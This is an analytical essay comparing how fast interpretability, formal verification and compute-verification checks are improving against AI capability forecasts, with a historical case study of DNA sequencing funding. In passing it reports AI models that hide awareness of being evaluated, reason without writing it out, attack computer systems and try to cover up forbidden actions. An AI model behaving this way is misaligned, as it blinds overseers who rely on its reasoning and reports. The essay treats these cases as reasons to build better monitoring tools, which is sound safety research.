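An AI model's behavior comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can tell by looking at the numbers why the model gave a particular answer. This matters most if a model behaves deceptively, because it might pass any test of its outward behavior. Interpretability could constrain such a model by exposing what its behavior does not show.

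In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that interpretability has to mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He hoped for something like a brain scan for models, with a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

Amodei wrote in the essay that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the AI arrived that early and his bet was right, the scan would come three to nine years after the AI it was supposed to examine. Anthropic also set itself the less demanding goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

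Amodei proposed using export controls on chips to gain time. The controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Two years would not close even the smallest of those gaps. However, such powerful AI could arrive later, since 2026 and 2027 were only the earliest dates Amodei considered plausible. A scan that finds only some problems is also still useful.

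### Why counting concepts does not measure progress

The neurons in an AI model are simple computing units, only loosely similar to brain cells. Researchers found that some neurons in early image models responded to recognizable things such as wheels. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

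Anthropic and others then turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites the first model's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match ideas that a person would recognize, such as "genres of music that express discontent." Researchers can turn a feature up or down to see how the first model's behavior changes.

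Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make this at most about 3% of the total. Going from 30 million to a billion takes about five doublings. Even if someone had counted features every year, a date projected from those counts would not mean much, because larger models probably contain more concepts and a complete list would not show whether a model was dangerous.

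Some of the features may not be real. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods have a similar problem. Sparse autoencoders, among others, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

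In late 2026, researchers also began to question whether features were the right unit. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately.

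Other results support this conclusion. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes a second Goodfire post, in which switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Anthropic researchers found in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If these findings hold for the most capable models, researchers can save a lot of work by studying a model's own neurons without first training another model to untangle them. But Cammarata offers the idea as a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to companies' closed models.

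Researchers who understood every neuron would still have to explain the connections between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines this problem in a single-layer model. Two components that each make sense can have a strong connection that does nothing useful, for example because they are never active at the same time. Someone reading the connections like a computer program would wrongly conclude that this connection has a function.

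### From full explanation to working monitors

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to safety. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved when it recognized that it was being tested.

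Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team now concentrated on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for practical tools had grown. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

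Developers also rely on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Interpretability therefore has to cover more of a model's thinking as AI improves, which raises the threshold it must meet.

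The most successful recent tools translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method in which one language model describes a snapshot of the activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about what was happening inside the model.

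Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. With about a year left, Anthropic has not reached its goal for 2027.

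A better measure of progress than counting features would be how often investigators find a problem deliberately planted in a model. Amodei describes one such exercise, in which several teams found the problem, some with the help of interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated version, in which AI agents with their method did better than agents without it.

Repeating such a test every year would produce a performance curve for interpretability. So far there are only scattered results on different models, too few for a usable curve, so calling interpretability slow is only a judgment. Even a good series would be hard to interpret, because planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, and a flat detection rate could mean that the tools had improved as fast as the models had become harder to inspect.

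### Proofs that programs are correct

Formal proof applies to software, including programs that AI writes and programs that people use to contain AI or protect computers from it. Testing tries only some of the possible inputs, while a formal proof covers every input that its specification allows. A small, trusted program can check each step of the proof.

The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers published a proof in 2009 that its code does exactly what its specification requires. The code has only about 8,700 lines, but the developers reported spending about 20 person-years on the proof, or 11 excluding the tools they had to build. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) names another early success, the CompCert compiler, which turns C programs into machine code and comes with a proof that its output behaves as the original program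 should.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* surveys landmark projects from 2008 to 2022 and finds that a typical team verified about 2,558 lines of code per person-year. The figure for seL4 is only about 435, counting the full 20 person-years. The survey is the closest thing to a performance curve for formal proof, but it cannot provide a reliable rate of improvement because it covers few projects, and they verified different kinds of software with different tools.

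AI has since reduced the work people have to do. An early test by the research company Galois, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert to act as project manager. Category Labs reports in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that in July 2025 it spent four person-weeks proving by hand that a blockchain system could always collect its transaction fees. The company later guessed that AI could do more than 95% of that work, which would leave about one day for a person.

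In February 2026, the verification company Theorem Labs used AI in its *lf-lean* project to translate 1,276 textbook statements from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean, and to prove that each translation meant the same as the original. AI completed 97% without help. The rest depended on six very hard statements, which people spent about 15 hours solving before AI completed the remainder.

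The project shows that AI needs this work split into small steps. More than 90% of the statements depended on earlier ones, and AI failed every time it attempted more than nine linked statements at once. Theorem Labs therefore gave it the earlier statements already completed, so it had to prove only one new statement at a time.

Theorem Labs estimates that the verification would have taken 2.5 person-years and calls the result a 350-fold speed-up. It says the estimate comes from 215,000 lines of proof, but at 2,558 lines a year those would take 84 years. The estimate makes sense only for the roughly 6,000 lines of the original text. The 15 hours also exclude the time people spent building the system, and textbook statements are simpler than most real software.

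Theorem Labs also adapted METR's time horizon to programs that AI both writes and proves correct, and concluded that verified programming was catching up with ordinary programming. The trend line is based on four benchmarks, including *lf-lean* itself, so it is suggestive at best.

By October 2026, AI could prove properties of real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude worked with Theorem's tools and researchers to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

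EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a computer. They establish that the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, but not that the programs give the right answers. These limits mean the proofs do not guarantee that the software is secure, but writing this many by hand would have been impractical.

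### Deciding what to prove

Both of these projects got their specifications with little human effort. In *lf-lean*, software derived each specification from the original statement, because a translation is correct if it means the same thing. For the 123 libraries, software converted existing tests into specifications, and "does not crash" means much the same for every program. Theorem Labs argues that people can also define correctness once and reuse the definition indefinitely for other tasks, such as making a program faster without changing what it does.

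That works when there is already something to compare the new program with, or a simple failure to rule out, but usually there is neither. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) use the example of a queue shared by several parts of a program at the same time. Before anyone can prove that it works, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, what happens if memory runs out, and which operations other parts of the program may interrupt. They say that experts spent years on seL4's specification before any proof mattered.

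When AI also writes the specification, it can prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a system that received a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The system translated the step into formal language but specified that x was a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The false statement became provable because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any statement can be proved from an impossible assumption.

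*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such failures are. AI generated specifications and proofs for programs in 762 tasks, producing 13,716 results. One program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required the answer to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would have accepted [9], and the proof still succeeded.

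Wang and colleagues then ran three checks on the results that the proof software had accepted. They looked for specifications that required nothing or ruled out every input, tested the specifications on examples, and compared them with reference specifications. Only 42.3% passed all three. The true share of good specifications may be higher, because the comparison can fail even when two specifications agree. The references were not fully reliable either, as Wang and colleagues judged that 36 of the 61 that looked suspicious probably had defects.

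Specifying safe behavior for an AI system is harder still. An engineer can state precisely that a program must never send data over a network, but it is much less clear how to express "does not mislead the user" mathematically, because whether a statement misleads someone depends on what that person knows and wants. AI can speed up part of this work by suggesting specifications and looking for cases where they give bad results. People still have to decide what they want and notice when a draft fails to capture it.

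By Amdahl's law, if writing and reviewing the specification takes a third of the effort, even instant proofs would make the whole project only three times as fast. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* still describes verifying programs of under 200,000 lines as resource-intensive, and it recommends more benchmarks for writing specifications, which could eventually be used to track performance on this step over time.

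Even a good specification covers only the parts of a system that it describes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher attacked a verified data-compression program and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that the program runs on. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

### Checks on what computers do

If governments or companies agreed to limit the training of powerful AI, each would want to know whether the others were complying, and to show its own compliance without handing over its models. Checks on computing are meant to solve this problem. They directly constrain the people who run AI chips, and only indirectly the AI.

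One approach builds the check into the chip. For example, a chip could keep a signed record of the programs it has run, or refuse to run certain jobs without permission. The other uses a cryptographic proof, a short file that lets anyone check that a particular computation produced a particular result. The proof can keep the model secret.

The natural measure of progress is overhead, the extra time or computing power that a check requires. Cryptographic proofs have had very high overhead. *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. A modern AI chip needs about a second for the same run without a proof, so the proof took hundreds of times as long.

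Protected modes on chips slow computing down much less. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured slowdowns of less than 7% for most language model queries. These modes hide data from the computer's owner and can confirm which software is running, but users have to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

These results are two years old and measure different things, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of improvement. Research is continuing, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists progress on "provable inference for large language models" among its recent work.

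For chip features, overhead may matter less than the time it takes to design, manufacture and install new chips. If the world's computing power doubles every T years, every new chip has the feature and no old chips retire, then after t years the share of computing power that has it is

1 − 2^(−t/T)

With a doubling time of one year, the share reaches 75% after two years, so rapid growth in AI helps the feature spread. But the remaining 25% equals all the computing power the world had when the first chips with the feature appeared. Anyone who kept those older chips could still train models as large as those of that time without being checked. Rival governments also have to agree to the checks, and how long that takes depends little on engineering.

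### Which tools improve as AI improves

The technologies differ greatly in how much AI progress helps them.

| Technology | What AI speeds up most | What it speeds up least |
|---|---|---|
| Neural recording | Separating the signals of different neurons | Making safe probes and placing them in brains |
| Brain mapping | Tracing neurons and correcting errors | Preparing and imaging tissue |
| Interpretability | Running experiments and describing what they find | Confirming that an explanation is true |
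| Formal proof | Writing proofs | Deciding what to prove |
| Checks on computing | Writing software and improving cryptographic methods | Making and installing chips, and reaching agreements |

Interpretability and formal proof benefit more than neural recording because most of their experiments run on computers. Amodei notes that it is much easier to collect data on artificial neural networks than on biological ones. Researchers can test an idea about a language model by running thousands of copies, but after implanting an electrode they have to wait months to see whether the surrounding neurons survive. No one has measured past rates of progress in interpretability and formal proof, but they would probably underestimate progress over the next few years.

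AI progress also makes interpretability harder, though, because new models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In addition, the best tools for translating a model's activity into text are language models that start out as copies of the model under study. If that model is deceptive, researchers cannot assume that its copies will describe it honestly.

Formal proof largely avoids this problem, because a simple checking program can reject a bad proof no matter how capable or untrustworthy the AI that wrote it is. People can therefore use very powerful AI to write proofs before they know whether to trust it, as long as they read the specification themselves.

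## How fast AI capability is growing

Researchers track AI progress mainly with five measures. Two measure what models can do: the length of tasks they can complete and their combined score across many tests. The other three are the computing power used in training, the capacity of the AI chips sold, and the efficiency of training methods.

### The length of tasks

The seven-month doubling time given earlier for METR's time horizon is an average for 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days). To measure a model's horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then fits a curve relating the human working time to the model's chance of success. The horizon is the working time at which that chance is 50%.

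In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because models could already do most of the tasks. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable if they were made with its original tasks. If the horizon has kept doubling every 4.3 months since February, it was about 60 hours by December, but METR cannot confirm this with those tasks.

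In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

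The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about five months of progress at the recent pace.

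A bigger problem is that METR's original tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI's performance on real work would trail its benchmark performance by under two years if both grew at the same pace, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

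### A combined test score

Most tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models released years apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

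High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

### Computing power and efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Fourfold annual growth from that level would have taken leading models past 10²⁷ by 2026.

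Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since reported much lower figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates have usually been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers need a lot of compute to test ideas for better algorithms.

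Chip sales show how much computing power is becoming available to everyone. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Sales figures do not separate capacity used to train new models from capacity used to run existing ones.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that it improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take about a sixth as many operations a year later.

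A small experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found much slower gains. It trained small models using published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

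Two things could explain much of the difference. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and some improvements work only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for a design that saves 10% at small scale but makes large training runs four times as efficient.

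The experiment also covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared openly available models that predicted text equally well after pretraining. Their ECI scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, so a large share of progress probably comes from later training.

### Why the doubling times are not comparable

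| Measure | Recent growth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubles every 4.3 months | Few long tasks, and most are tidier than real work |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | Arbitrary scale |
| Training compute | Four- to fivefold a year in 2024 | Companies rarely publish it |
| Chip capacity sold per quarter | Doubles every 9 months | Does not show what the chips do |
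| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 4.6 months | Depends on model size and on which training stages count |

These figures can't be compared with the 5.2 years that electrode recording takes to double. The ECI, for example, has an arbitrary zero point, so doubling a score has no meaning. At 14 points a year, a score of 162 would take nearly 12 years to double, which would make AI look slower than electrode recording.

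Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, even though it has a true zero and a familiar unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as difficult for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

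Doubling the compute doesn't make a model twice as dangerous. A model that can do nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may be of little use to an attacker working alone, and a small improvement that adds the last step could matter more than several earlier doublings. We can instead compare the date when a safety tool will reach its threshold with the date of its deadline.

### From a trend to a deadline

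Forecasters turn a trend into a deadline by naming a capability, deciding what score it corresponds to, and calculating when the trend will reach that score. If the doubling time is constant, they multiply it by the number of doublings still needed, as with neuron counts.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has used this approach for what it calls an Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo assumed that an Automated Coder would require a horizon of one year of human work at 80% reliability, and that the horizon was doubling every four months.

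If the current horizon at that reliability is two hours, AI needs a 1,000-fold improvement to reach a working year, which is about 2,000 hours. That is ten doublings, which take 40 months. Kokotajlo previously required a horizon of three working years and assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which would give 64 months. The revision therefore shortens the forecast by two years. Six to nine months of that come from the lower requirement, which Kokotajlo chose because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

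Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new date is earlier than this simple calculation gives because, in the project's model, progress speeds up as AI helps with research.

The weakest step is choosing the required score. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work. This speedup is closer to the capability they want to predict, but it has to be estimated.

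### How much AI research AI already does

Automating AI research is a natural deadline because it could make every later capability arrive sooner. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most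 informative.

Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the two normally contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If efficiency normally contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

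Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If output is proportional to the square root of each, tripling output without more computing power takes nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally reported about 12, but each step of Cotra's estimate adds uncertainty.

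In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a less dramatic explanation, that Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If that is right, the speed-up happened once and need not lead to another. METR attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is better.

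### Can automated research keep speeding up?

Forethought, a research organization, argues that automating AI research might make AI software improve faster and faster (Eth and Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Once AI does all the research, better software has the same effect as adding researchers, who can then improve the software further even if nobody adds any chips.

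Whether this accelerates depends on a number r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest model, each doubling of software takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each takes 79% as long as the last. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer. Starting with a doubling that takes five months, ten doublings would take 22 months in the first case and 22 years in the second.

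Past progress is an imperfect guide to r because researchers had more chips every year. Some of the improvements they found are useful only with more training compute, so AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would benefit less from them. Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute changes little in that time.

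In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing new methods from building products with them and from people adopting those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite electricity, which took nearly 40 years after the first power station to raise productivity noticeably, partly because factories had to reorganize around it. They also doubt that AI can learn everything it needs inside a computer, since much knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world.

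The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already use chatbots for important work without waiting for their institutions to approve. Its scenario requires little adoption because the AI first speeds up research inside the company that built it. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised by the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks.

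Both sides could be right, because different safety tools have different deadlines. A tool for inspecting an AI before its developer lets it run research has to be ready by the time that research begins, however slowly hospitals and banks adopt AI. But a tool for preventing harm from AI in hospitals isn't needed until hospitals rely on AI.

### Forecasts and the time left

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

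| What the method projects | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Overall progress, in a model adjusted to match METR's findings | February 2027 |
| AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| How much each extra ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Reports by staff of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

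All the forecasters think AI able to automate all white-collar work will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Most of the methods depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's data about itself, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent sources.

Forecasters have recently both underestimated and overestimated AI progress by large margins. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much by November as METR's report implied. In January, Cotra expected the best time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. But Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run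 at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening in 2027 as in the scenario.

If the deadline is mid-2028, slow tools have about 18 months from December 2026. At their usual rates, electrode recording would improve by 22% in that time and calcium imaging would nearly double. With a deadline of mid-2029, electrode recording would improve by 40%. If the deadline depends on adoption instead, and adoption takes 20 years, electrode recording would improve about 14-fold, enough to go from 10,000 neurons to about 140,000, which is still far short of a mouse brain.

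Forethought's argument matters most for tools that won't be ready by AGI but could be ready before much more capable AI arrives. Emulation would probably take at least a year after AGI, so it could help only if the more capable AI took longer than that. Cotra's simplest extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year, and a simple model by Davidson also gives about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. If they can't (r is below 1) and chips remain scarce, there could be many years to develop emulation.

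## What happened to improvement rates under large funding programmes

Governments have often spent heavily to speed up a technology. Some of these technologies have long performance records, so we can check whether improvement got faster after the funding arrived or continued at its earlier rate.

### The slope test

The exponent k in Moore's law is the slope of the performance curve on a logarithmic chart. The test compares this slope before and after the funding.

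A curve can also jump to a higher level, usually because a new method replaces an old one, and then continue at its old slope. A jump saves a fixed number of years, but a steeper slope saves more when the threshold is further away. Suppose the number of neurons recorded with electrodes doubles every 5.2 years and has to increase 100-fold, which would take 35 years. A tenfold jump would cut that to 17 years, and so would halving the doubling time. If the number has to increase 10,000-fold, which would take 69 years, the jump would cut that to 52 years and halving the doubling time would cut it to 35.

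Random good and bad years make small changes in slope hard to detect. If the yearly shocks have a typical size K, and there are m₁ years of data before the funding and m₂ after it, the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is

K √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

For electrodes, the slope k is about 0.13 per year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.2 years. Farmer and Lafond's rule for other technologies suggests that the year-to-year noise, K, would then be about 0.12. With data from 1990 to 2013 and from 2013 to 2025, the standard error of the change in slope is about 0.043. The slope would have to rise by about 0.085, or two standard errors, for the change to be distinguishable from noise, which means the doubling time would have to fall to 3.2 years. A program that cut it to four years would be a great success, but the test would probably not detect the change.

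Even a clear change in the rate would not prove that the money caused it. Funders like technologies that already seem close to a breakthrough, so progress might have sped up without the funding. Other advances, such as cheaper computer chips, may arrive at the same time. Research can take a decade or more to produce a usable device, so the change may be due to earlier grants. A steady rate does not prove that the money did nothing, since progress might have slowed without it.

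### DNA sequencing

The Human Genome Project (1990–2003) set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. The United States spent about $2.7 billion on it, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American part. That paid for much more than one genome, including genetic maps, work on other species and new technology. Producing the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

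The slope test cannot show how the Human Genome Project affected sequencing costs. NHGRI began collecting cost reports from its sequencing centers only in 2001, when the project was nearly over, so there is no comparable cost curve from before it.

The test works better for a second programme. In 2004, NHGRI began awarding grants for new sequencing methods, aiming to cut costs 100-fold in five years and another 100-fold in the next five. The figures below come from the cost records in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

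| Period | Cost of a human genome | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 22% | 2.8 years |

NHGRI compares its sequencing cost curve with Moore's law for computer chips, which would halve the cost every two years, or cut it by 29% a year. Sequencing costs fell slightly faster than that before 2008 and much faster for the next four years, but they have fallen more slowly since 2011.

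Between 2007 and 2011 the slope rose by nearly six standard errors, too much to be noise, but those years were the steepest part of the curve. From October 2007 to May 2022 the cost fell by 48% a year, only 1.3 standard errors from the earlier rate. So there was a large jump, but there is no clear evidence of a lasting change in slope.

The cost of sequencing was $7,743 in 2011. If it had kept falling at its pre-2008 rate, it would have reached that level in about 2023, so the jump put sequencing 12 years ahead of its old trend. By 2022 the lead had shrunk to under eight years, because the cost fell more slowly after the jump than before it.

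The program met its first target when the cost of sequencing a genome fell below $100,000 between July and October 2009, five years after the first grants. It missed its second target, $1,000 by about 2014. A genome still cost $5,731 in October 2014, and NHGRI's figure did not fall below $1,000 until November 2019.

The jump's timing partly reflects how NHGRI kept its records. The costs up to October 2007 are for machines based on Sanger sequencing, the method used in the Human Genome Project. In January 2008 it switched to the costs of newer machines, some of which were already on sale. The size of the jump depends on the measure. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a million bases of raw sequence fell 26-fold, but the cost of a genome fell only fivefold because the new machines read DNA in much shorter pieces, so the centers had to cover each genome 30 times instead of six.

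### Did the grants cause the jump?

Schloss, who directed the program, writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that it helped fund versions of nearly all the newer sequencing technologies now on the market. But the methods behind the 2008 jump were already well advanced when the grants began. Solexa, the British company whose method came to dominate, started in 1998, and its competitor 454 Life Sciences was selling a machine by 2005. The grants may have helped such companies improve their machines, but they can hardly have been the reason the companies developed them.

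Earlier grants had more time to produce results. Stephen Quake received one in 1997 for reading single molecules of DNA, and a company based on that work sold its first machine 11 years later, in 2008. Another group received a grant in 1995 to pull DNA through a tiny hole, or nanopore, and identify the bases as they passed. In 1996 it published evidence that the idea could work, but by Schloss's account the first commercial nanopore sequencer came out in 2015, 20 years after the grant.

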